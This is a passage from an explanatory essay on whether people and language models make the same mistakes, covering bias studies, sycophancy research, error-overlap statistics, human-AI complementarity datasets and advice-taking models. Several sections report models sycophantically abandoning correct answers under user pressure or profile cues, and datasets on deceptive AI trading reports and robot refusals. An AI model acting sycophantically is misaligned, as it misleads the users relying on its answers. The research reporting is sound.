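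The third study tested loss aversion. The models read about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version most people avoided the losses, and in the other most took the gambles. The models then chose whether to accept the same coin tosses. Yechiam and Tarabeih used the models' answers to estimate how many times more heavily a loss counted than an equal gain, so 1 means no loss aversion. For GPT-4o the estimate was 1.22 to 1.26 after it read about cautious people and 1.07 after it read about gamblers. For Qwen the estimates were 1.74 and about 0.94. Whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference, although a result from 43 people should carry much less weight.

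In the last study, the models read real research on loss aversion. One review estimated that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains and described this as a bias. Another put the figure at 1.31, and a third, which reanalyzed the first review's data, put it at only 1.07. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when it had read no paper, 1.79 times after reading the summary of the first review, and 1.04 times after reading the summary of the third. With the full papers, its figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's figures changed less, to 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two summaries. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because research that describes a bias as a mistake leads the model to show the same bias.

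The instructions asked the models to answer using only the information provided, which weakens that conclusion. A model following them could reasonably answer as the people in the paper did. The result is therefore less informative about what GPT-4o would recommend to someone asking for ordinary advice.

All of these reports were in the prompt, so the studies don't show that a model learns biases from similar reports during training. They are better evidence that shared errors can come from materials the person and the model both use. If the manager pastes in a company memo warning that managers usually offer too little for this kind of job, the chatbot might treat the low offers as a guide to the right salary.

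Shared materials can make two judges' errors correlate even when the judges have nothing else in common. Suppose the manager and the chatbot both start from the same salary survey. The survey's errors have a spread of $6,000, and each judge adds independent errors with a spread of $8,000. Each judge's total error then has a spread of $10,000, and the error correlation is 0.36. If the survey is also $6,000 too low on average, both judges inherit that bias. A second chatbot that reads the same survey would have the same problem, no matter how it was trained.

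### When the user supplies the error

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user when it shouldn't, for instance by giving up a correct answer. It differs from the other causes in that the user's error leads to the model's, so even a model with no bias of its own can give a biased answer.

Suppose again that the manager's estimates are $20,000 too low on average and the chatbot is unbiased, with independent noise of the same spread as before. If the manager asks for a figure without mentioning their own, averaging the two estimates gives a squared error of 150. If the manager types in their estimate first and the chatbot moves halfway towards it, the chatbot's answer is already the average of the two. Averaging that answer with the manager's estimate gives the manager's estimate three quarters of the weight. The squared error rises to 287.5, a typical miss of about $17,000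 instead of $12,000, and the correlation between the manager's and the chatbot's errors rises from 0 to 0.71. The chatbot's answer now includes half of the manager's noise as well as half of their bias, so it partly confirms even a one-off bad guess.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a sentence favors a wrong one. They tested 13 versions of five open model families, from base models to released assistants, on multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly. When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, the tuned models switched to the wrong option in 12% to 52% of cases. When the user wrote the same sentence after the model had answered, these models switched in 61% to 100% of cases.

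The two situations seem to have different origins. Base models already gave weight to a claim included in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Tuning mostly kept this order and widened the differences in most model families. Similarly, Claude Haiku's price for a T-shirt moved further when McKinsey suggested a price than when an intern did. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. So a manager who only mentions the $60,000 offer may be influencing the answer.

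The tendency to give way to an objection, by contrast, mostly came with tuning. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base did. In one family, this tendency was strongest after instruction tuning, and later training on preferences reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage. These were mostly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current assistants.

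*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that human raters reward agreement only slightly, though researchers often blame such ratings for sycophancy. In three large collections of ratings, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. It also depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in one collection preferred agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly preferred disagreement.

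The same study found a larger effect from information about the user. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they were with a different user, while long neutral text slightly lowered it. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could therefore lean towards the manager's views on pay even if the manager leaves their guess out of the question. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person.

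### Cases that are hard for any judge

A person and a model may also fail on the same cases because those cases are difficult. Suppose both always answer the same 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and guess independently at random on the other 40%. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375, although neither influences the other and no evidence misleads them.

This is also the highest correlation that difficulty alone can produce between two judges who are each right 80% of the time, as long as neither is more likely to be wrong than right on any question. A higher figure means that something misled both judges, such as a common belief or a misleading file, but a lower figure doesn't rule this out.

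For numerical estimates, difficulty alone need not make errors correlated. If the manager and the chatbot both miss by more on unusual jobs, but in independent directions, averaging still removes half of their noise. The errors become correlated if both fall back on a typical figure. If a job deserves $120,000 for reasons missing from the information they have, both might reasonably estimate $80,000. This error would look like a shared bias against unusual jobs, but it would come from missing evidence, and a third judge without that evidence would probably make it too.

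Users can also sway a model more easily on difficult cases. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a wrong suggestion in the question had about the same effect on the model's probabilities whether or not the model was sure of its answer. It changed the answer mainly when the model had only slightly favored its original one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes models with low confidence as susceptible to anchoring even when they were accurate. People probably ask for advice most often when they are unsure, and the model will be unsure on some of those questions too. The manager's guess may influence the chatbot's answer most on the questions where both are unsure.

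### The same answer from a different process

A model whose bias scores match people's may not produce the bias in the same way. Loss aversion in a person may come from how losing money feels, while GPT-4o became loss-averse after reading that other people were. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) gives a more direct reason to doubt that the causes match. In six small models, higher anchors generally led to higher estimates, but the anchor's measured contribution to the probabilities behind the answers did not always rise with the estimates. The paper compares these results with the original human experiment only as historical context, because people had answered one question and the models several.

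This objection doesn't matter for a single decision, because the squared error of an average depends on the two judges' errors, not on what produced them. The process does matter for predicting the next decision. If the chatbot's low figure came from the manager's guess, a colleague who guesses high will get a high figure from the same chatbot, but if it came from articles about pay, the colleague will get a low figure too. Similarly, a test that finds human-like anchoring in a model is weak evidence about the manager's question unless the same process is at work there.

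The cause also determines which remedy can work. Switching to another company's chatbot might help with a bias that came from tuning, but it won't help if the manager pastes the same faulty survey into the new one. Leaving the manager's first guess out of the question removes its influence, but not a bias from training. Some biases from training may also be harder to remove than others. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing the data, for example with equal numbers of men and women in well-paid jobs, but that cognitive biases pervade language and are harder to correct.

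## Do people and models get the same cases wrong?

Finding the cause of a shared error doesn't show how often such errors happen. To measure that, researchers have to give a person and a model the same questions, with known answers, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the manager and the chatbot each predict whether 100 past candidates accepted their first offer, and each gets 80 right.

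### Measuring the overlap

Accurate judges agree often even when they share no tendency to err, so how often a person and a model agree doesn't by itself show whether they tend to get the same cases wrong. If the manager's and the chatbot's errors are independent, both are right about 64 candidates and both are wrong about 4, so they agree about 68. The table compares pairs of equally accurate judges on yes-or-no questions, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.5 between whether one judge is right and whether the other is.

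| Accuracy of each judge | Agreement, independent errors | Agreement, correlation 0.5 | Oracle ceiling, independent errors | Oracle ceiling, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 76% | 84% | 72% |
| 80% | 68% | 84% | 96% | 88% |
| 90% | 82% | 91% | 99% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time and err independently can agree more often than two judges who are each right 60% of the time and share many errors. So a manager who notices that a chatbot nearly always agrees with them has learned little about whether the two make the same mistakes.

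The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy of always choosing the right answer when either judge has it, which equals 100% minus the share of cases that both get wrong. No method of choosing between the two answers can exceed this ceiling, and reaching it in practice requires knowing which judge is right.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with image-recognition networks. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, applied to right-or-wrong marks:

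error consistency = (observed agreement - expected agreement)/(1 - expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that independent errors would produce. If the manager and the chatbot agree about 84 of 100 candidates, and expected agreement is 68, their error consistency is (0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases.

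For two equally accurate judges, error consistency equals the correlation between their marks. For judges of unequal accuracy, error consistency is lower than the correlation, and neither measure can reach 1, because the weaker judge must fail on some cases where the stronger one succeeds. If one judge is 70% accurate and the other 90%, their marks can have a correlation of at most 0.51 and an error consistency of at most 0.41. A low figure for an unequal pair can therefore come from the gap in skill.

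Small samples make both measures unreliable. With 160 cases, the number *Beyond accuracy* uses to simulate independent judges, chance alone will often produce a value as high as 0.15 or as low as -0.15. *LAION-C* (2025) tested image-recognition models on pictures unlike their training data and found error consistency between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45, in line with earlier work.

### The same questions for people and language models

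These figures are for image-recognition networks and may differ for chatbots. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI assistant's report was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions. The human answer to each question was the most common one among three raters working without a model's help, and each model's answer was its most common one across five attempts.

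People answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 65.3%. The table compares the overlap in their results with the overlap expected from independent errors at the same accuracies.

| | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

The oracle ceiling was 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone. If the errors had been independent, the ceiling would have been 87.0%, so shared errors reduced the possible gain by about nine points.

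On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the mark correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Pairing people with either model gave an oracle ceiling of 78% to 79%, while pairing the two models gave 74.9%. People were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This agrees with Hogarth's result about adding an expert whose judgements differ from the group's. Someone who has already asked one chatbot may gain more from asking a few colleagues than from asking a second chatbot.

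The 0.41 is an average over very different tasks. Shi and colleagues give accuracies and ceilings for each dataset, and the correlations between people and Sonnet can be calculated from these. The table leaves out the two smallest datasets, which had 58 and 106 test questions.

| Task | People | Sonnet | Oracle ceiling | Mark correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a robot refuse this instruction? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 0.57 |
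| Facts about cultures | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 0.42 |
| Is this message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 0.41 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% | 0.37 |
| Facts to look up | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 0.33 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 0.18 |

The last row has the largest gap between Sonnet and the ceiling, at 17 points, but guessing could produce a gap that large. The question has only two options, and both the people and Sonnet did about as well as chance. Two people guessing independently would have an oracle ceiling of 75%, because at least one of them would be right three times out of four, yet no method could tell which one to believe. Some of the 12.7% of questions that only the people got right must also be lucky guesses, so the ceiling of 78.0% overstates what a good combination could achieve.

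Mistakes in the answer key instead raise the correlation. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's official answers to be correct. Suppose 10% of the official answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong, and two judges were each right 80% of the time with independent errors. Their marks would have a correlation of 0.17, because a wrong key marks both judges wrong when both are right. At least one official answer in the robot dataset looks doubtful, because it expects the robot to refuse to slice a potato.

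Using three raters per question also matters because a vote removes many individual slips. On the cultural questions, a single rater was right 60% of the time, and the vote of three was right 71% of the time. A manager working alone would make more errors than such a committee, and more of them would be personal slips that we have no reason to expect a model to repeat.

The results also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a combination can't improve much on a source that is nearly always right. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model was already right 95.8% of the time, so people could add at most 4.2 points, however different their errors were. The opportunity they found is real for hard tasks, but it is weak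 evidence of how often a person can correct a current model on an ordinary question.

### Which side to believe

People and Sonnet often erred in different directions. In one group of questions about deception, an AI trading agent received an insider tip and then reported to its manager. Sonnet alone wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive, and the people alone made that mistake on only two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the people missed, and the people caught none that Sonnet missed.

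On the robot tasks, excluding those with many steps, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have carried out. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted. So people leaned towards refusing and Sonnet towards going ahead. In both examples, people and the model had different biases, and each could correct some of the errors caused by the other's bias.

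To use such differences, someone needs a *router*, a rule that decides for each question whether to take the human or the model's answer. Shi and colleagues tested several, most of them based on confidence. One chose whichever side was more confident, and another chose the people whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They combined these rules with different datasets, ways of measuring and adjusting confidence, and pairings of raters with models, which gave 260 set-ups. (Half of the set-ups used raters who had seen suggestions from a model.)

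The rule used for each set-up was the one that did best on the test questions, which favours the routers because nobody could have known in advance which rule to pick. The chosen rules were still 0.3 points less accurate on average than the better of the two sources. When all the test questions are pooled, choosing the more confident source does a little better, raising accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9% for Sonnet and unassisted raters. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%. The two results differ partly because the first gives small and large datasets equal weight and compares the router with whichever source was better on each dataset.

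A router has to detect when the model is wrong, and confidence is only a moderate guide to that. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%, where chance would be 50%. Agreement among the three raters did slightly worse, at 64%. Even a perfectly *calibrated* judge, one whose answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, can be useless for routing if it gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

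Routers fail most clearly when a model repeats the same mistake each time. On the unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's attempts often gave the same wrong answer. A router that measured confidence by the agreement between attempts therefore relied on Sonnet and missed 39 corrections that people had supplied. Across the robot tasks and both deception datasets, two different kinds of router missed the same corrections in about 59% of the cases where a human correction was available. On the other five datasets, this overlap was only 3% to 4%.

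A simple rule based on the answers sometimes looks better than confidence for deciding when to use the human answer. Each cultural question offered several statements to mark as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true and disagreed with the people, the people were right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 cases and the people in 20. Taking the human answer only when Sonnet marked more than one statement true would have added 73 correct answers out of 1,227, or six percentage points. The rule works because 1,141 of the official answers have exactly one true statement. The researchers also noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it might not help on another set of questions.

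### When the model is much better

A lower error correlation doesn't guarantee more room for correction. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The questions covered graduate-level science, long reading passages, fact-finding and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%.

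The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their marks was about 0.29, lower than the 0.41 in the later study, yet the people had less opportunity to correct the model. They were 19 points less accurate than the model, compared with only three points in the later study, so they had fewer right answers to contribute.

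The best router reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain. Their routers used the model's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions.

People also did worse on the questions where the model was unsure, as we would expect if both find the same questions hard. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident for each type of task, its accuracy fell to 37.7% and people's fell to 28.4%. A person who turns to a colleague whenever the chatbot seems unsure will often be asking about cases that the colleague finds hard too.

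Xu and colleagues found some consistent differences between people's errors and the model's. In conversations with a hidden purpose, people noticed attempts at emotional manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. In the records of AI agents, people recognised signs of everyday fraud but missed sabotage inside routine operations. Shi and colleagues later turned these patterns into written instructions for a router, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the model should answer it. On average, the router was about one point less accurate than the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns that seemed to separate human errors from the model's in one collection of tasks did not help on the next.

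### Forecasts and the luck of the outcome

The correlation between human and model errors differs greatly between two other datasets. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of people and GPT-5 on 181 forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a public test of predictions about future events. The correlation was only 0.216 between the errors of people and the smaller GPT-5-mini when they predicted how large an effect researchers would find in each of 43 survey experiments. The first figure seems to mean that people and GPT-5 make almost identical mistakes about the future.

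Much of the overlap between people's and models' forecasting errors may come from luck. A forecaster gives a probability, but the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so even someone who correctly gives an event a 50% chance is off by half. Nearly every forecast is too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so the luck of the outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way.

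Suppose that every event has a 50% chance, and that the manager and the chatbot each misjudge this chance by about 10 percentage points, independently of each other. Their forecasts miss the outcome by the luck of the event plus their own misjudgement:

error = (chance - outcome) + misjudgement

The first part, luck, has an average square of 0.25 and is identical for both. The second part, misjudgement, has an average square of 0.01. The error correlation is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96, even though their misjudgements are unrelated. Luck matters less if some events are nearly certain, but if its average square were 0.15, the correlation would still be 0.94.

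As the high correlation suggests, averaging would barely change the squared error, which would fall from 0.26 to 0.255. But 0.25 of that error was unavoidable, and averaging removes half of the remaining 0.01. A correlation of 0.963 is therefore compatible with a person and a model correcting each other's misjudgements about as well as two independent judges would.

The human forecasts and GPT-5's both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514, although they came from experts, and GPT-5's had 0.451. The paper doesn't explain why. A statistical correction that fits the human forecasts to the outcomes lowers their error to 0.154, so they did contain some useful information.

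The experts may have been confidently wrong about many of these questions. A mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes could also produce the 0.514, and it would raise the correlation by making people and the model look wrong on the same questions, as a faulty answer key would. Until somebody explains the 0.514, the 0.963 correlation is weak evidence about how similarly people and models misjudge the future.

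The survey experiments avoid the yes-or-no problem because the answer is the measured size of an effect. The measurement contains some random error shared by all forecasters, which may also raise the 0.216 a little. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than people, with a squared error of 0.0285 compared with 0.0104. Adding its forecasts to the corrected human ones with the cautious rule from the same paper lowered the squared error by less than 3%. The same rule produced no visible improvement on the forecasting questions.

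### Physicians and models

The evidence from medical diagnosis is more favourable. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. This held across medical specialties and levels of experience. Zöller and colleagues attribute the improvement to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

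The open-ended form of the question probably helped. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer. A patient's symptoms can suggest dozens of wrong diagnoses, and judges who are wrong for different reasons will usually name different diseases. Suppose two physicians and a model are each right half of the time, independently, and never give the same wrong diagnosis. Their most common answer, with ties broken at random, is right 62.5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the majority answer of three such judges would be right 50% of the time, no better than one judge alone.

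Mark correlations miss this advantage because they count two different wrong answers as a shared failure. If the manager thinks a candidate declined because of pay and the chatbot thinks it was the commute, both may be wrong, but their disagreement is at least a sign that the manager should look further. The manager gets no such sign when both give the same wrong reason.

The physicians and models judged separately, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with photographs, so the result doesn't show that a physician who reads a model's diagnosis will do equally well. The cases were also written summaries, for which someone had already chosen the symptoms to include, and the models are now more than two years old. If models have since improved faster than physicians, physicians may have less to add, as in the comparison with GPT-5-mini.

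### Similar mistakes on different problems

These studies partly support Schneier and Sanders's view that AI mistakes are unlike human ones. If a model's errors were random, as they suggest, the correlation with human errors would be about zero. The mark correlations are mostly positive, but two models still share more errors with each other than a model shares with people. Schneier and Sanders also wrote that models, unlike people, show no awareness of their ignorance. Sonnet's stated confidence counts against this, because it predicted Sonnet's errors better than agreement among the raters predicted theirs. But in the study with GPT-5-mini, the model's confidence did not predict its errors on the deception questions.

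People and models can also make the same kind of mistake on different problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the shape on the right red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

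To find out which rule a person might have followed, the researchers started with a short computer program for the correct rule. A language model proposed slightly changed versions, and the researchers kept only those that reproduced the person's wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of the wrong answers, both for people and for two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The programs show what rule would produce an answer, but the person or model may have arrived at it differently.

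People and models both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one, which sometimes fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both was to perform the right kind of operation but choose the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, and for 43% to 64% of the models', depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

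Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with each model's, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models' set-ups. Each success rate is an average over many people or ten model attempts, so individual slips had largely cancelled out and can't explain much of the difference. A manager and a chatbot could therefore have very similar biases, both preferring simple rules that fit only part of the evidence, and still correct each other on many cases.

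In everyday reasoning, the overlap seems larger. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a missing word. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". People averaged 71% correct. In a second group of 70 people, those who made a mistake tended to repeat it when they saw the same scene again, so inattention doesn't explain most of the errors.

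Across kinds of scene, people's accuracy and that of Google's small gemma-4-12b had a correlation of 0.89. This correlation overstates how often the two err on the same question, because it compares averages for whole categories, and the correlations for single scenes within a category were only moderate. It also comes from the model that matched people best out of 46, which was right only 61% of the time.

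DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which were right on 90% and 87% of the scenes, matched people's answers less closely than less accurate models did. People were wrong on 29% of the scenes, so even if all of GPT-5.2's errors fell on those scenes, it would still be right on more than half of them.

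## What happens to shared errors once a person sees the advice?

Most of the comparisons so far involve people and models that answered separately. In everyday use, the manager reads the chatbot's answer before deciding. If the two agree, the manager will probably feel more confident, and part of that extra confidence is justified. How much is justified depends on how often the two are wrong together.

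### What agreement is worth

Suppose again that the manager and the chatbot are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

An error correlation of r adds r × 0.8 × 0.2 to both shares. At r = 0.41, which Shi and colleagues measured between people and a model, this adds 6.6 percentage points to each.

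| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | How often they agree | How often the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 94% |
| 0.41 | 70.6% | 10.6% | 81.1% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 76.8% | 16.8% | 93.6% | 82% |

The manager alone is right 80% of the time, and at a correlation of 0.8 the chatbot's agreement raises that to only 82%. The correlation also makes the two agree very often. Of every 100 answers on which they agree, a manager who assumes their errors are independent expects 6 to be wrong, but 18 are.

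The robot questions in Shi and colleagues' data show the same effect. People were right on 84.7% of them, and when people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer, that answer was right about 86% of the time. If their errors had been independent, with the same accuracies, it would have been right 95% of the time.

A shared bias makes agreement between a person and a model less reliable only when they agree on the answer that the bias favours. In an earlier example, the manager and the chatbot both underestimated what candidates can earn elsewhere, so both leaned towards predicting that a candidate would accept $60,000. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, they are right 86% of the time when both predict acceptance and 98% of the time when both predict refusal.

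### Confidence from repeated evidence

People could allow for this by trusting agreement less when it comes from related sources. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, found that people tend to do the opposite. Participants estimated the calories in portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt, then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. On half of the trials, participants read that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they were the estimates in the pool closest to their own first answer. Extracts describing the design appear in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*.

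Advice raised participants' confidence only when they saw the estimates closest to their own. They also bet on their own accuracy more often in that case (58% versus 42%). Yet their revised estimates were more accurate when the advisers were chosen at random. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) reported in a conference abstract of the same title that participants knew how the opinions on each trial were chosen.

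A manager who sees three estimates chosen for being close to their own can't learn from them that their own is far off. Three random estimates will often disagree with the manager's and with each other, which is uncomfortable but gives the manager information for correcting the error. A sycophantic chatbot that has seen the manager's guess produces much the same result as choosing estimates close to it.

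People take some account of whether agreeing sources share the same evidence when this is obvious. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes experiments with tweets in which several sources relied either on separate evidence or on the same evidence. Participants found separate evidence more convincing when the relationship between the sources was unambiguous, but they didn't completely discount the repeated evidence. Connor Desai, one of the researchers, suggests that repetition may raise confidence simply by making a claim familiar.

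In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured how far people fail to correct for repetition. In one version of their experiment, participants estimated an unknown number. One group saw four noisy readings (810, -822, -99 and 409), which average 74.5. The other group saw 810 and the average of 810 with each of the other three readings (-6, 355.5 and 609.5). These four numbers average 442, because the first reading now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

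Participants could undo the repetition. For example, doubling -6 and subtracting 810 gives the reading of -822. The median estimate was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second, so the typical person in the second group only partly corrected for the repetition.

In the main version, Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (counting every reading once) to 1 (taking the reports at face value). The median was 0.68 when readings were repeated and 0.05 when they were not. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the median (0.65), and estimates did not improve over ten rounds. A statistical model split participants into two groups, with about 17% close to 0 and the other 83% at about 0.79.

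The median score fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants had the skills to solve the problem but approached it the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Directing their attention to the underlying readings had a large effect. A manager with one chatbot has a simpler task, with only two opinions to combine. But the manager can't see how much of the chatbot's answer rests on evidence the manager already has, whereas the participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped.

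### When advice makes a person worse

Overconfidence doesn't necessarily change the decision. Kong and colleagues work out when ignoring the overlap also leads to worse answers. As before, overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and a judge's signal is the sum of the effects of all the judge's cues.

The theory describes how a person uses advice with two numbers. *Trust* is the weight that the person gives to the AI's signal, where 1 means taking it at full strength. *Awareness* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the true overlap the person allows for. Somebody with no awareness decides by the sign of

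combined signal = own signal + trust × AI's signal

Somebody with full awareness and a trust of 1 uses the best combination of the two signals.

If the person and the model are equally skilled, a person who doesn't account for the overlap in their errors will be overconfident but give the same yes-or-no answers. Correcting for the overlap multiplies both signals by the same factor, 1/(1 + overlap), so their sum keeps its sign. If one is more skilled than the other, leaving out the correction also changes some answers.

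Suppose the manager has nine cues and is right 80% of the time, while a weaker chatbot has three cues and is right 69% of the time. All the cues are equally informative. The table shows what happens if the manager has a trust of 1 and no awareness.

| Chatbot's cues that the manager already has | Manager with advice | Best possible use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 81.6% | 82.4% |
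| 2 of 3 | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 78.6% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the chatbot's advice contains no new information, but it makes the manager less accurate. Three of the nine cues count twice, and when those three are misleading they can outweigh the other six. In the row above, the chatbot adds one new cue, and the benefit of that cue exactly offsets the harm from counting the other two twice.

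A better chatbot can also do more harm than a worse one. If the chatbot has only cues that the manager also has, a chatbot with one cue lowers the manager's accuracy to 79.1%, and one with three lowers it to 78.6%. Beyond three cues, the harm shrinks as the chatbot improves, and a chatbot with all nine cues leaves the manager's accuracy at 80%.

These losses are small. With a trust of 1, a manager at this level can lose at most about 1.4 points to double-counting. Excessive trust does more harm, and a manager who gives the three-cue chatbot triple weight falls to 75%. Giving it half weight limits the loss to half a point, so some distrust protects a person who doesn't notice the overlap.

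Kong and colleagues use the same rule to divide all cases into three regions, in which the person alone, the pair or the AI alone is the most accurate. For someone with no awareness, with t for trust and o for overlap, the advice does harm when

AI's cues/person's cues < (t + 2·o - 2)/t

and the AI alone is more accurate than the pair when

AI's cues/person's cues > (2·t - 1 + √((2·t - 1)² + 8·t·o))/(4·t·o)

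The next table converts these limits into the chatbot's accuracy for a manager who is right 80% of the time and has a trust of 1.

| Overlap | Manager alone is best | Pair is best | Chatbot alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Chatbot right up to 86% | Above 86% |
| 0.7 | Chatbot right below 70% | 70% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 0.9 | Chatbot right below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |

The more the person's and the AI's evidence overlaps, the closer in skill they must be for advice to be the best arrangement. This middle region, where advice is best, is narrower still if "yes" and "no" are not equally common. Amin and colleagues found that in their earlier framework the middle region can disappear at high overlap. The best choice then switches directly from the person to the AI as the AI improves.

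Both limits fall when the manager trusts the chatbot less. At half trust and an overlap of 0.9, the advice harms the manager only if the chatbot is right less than 74% of the time. But at an overlap of 0.5, the chatbot alone starts to outperform the pair when it is right 84% of the time instead of 86%, because a manager who gives good advice too little weight gains less from it. The best level of trust therefore depends on the chatbot's accuracy and the overlap, and isn't always 1.

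The theory leaves out shared bias. Its cues can mislead by chance, but none is consistently too high or too low. A salary survey that is always too low would mislead both the manager and the chatbot, and even a manager who knew exactly how much their information overlapped would have no reason to correct for the survey's bias.

### How much weight people gave the advice

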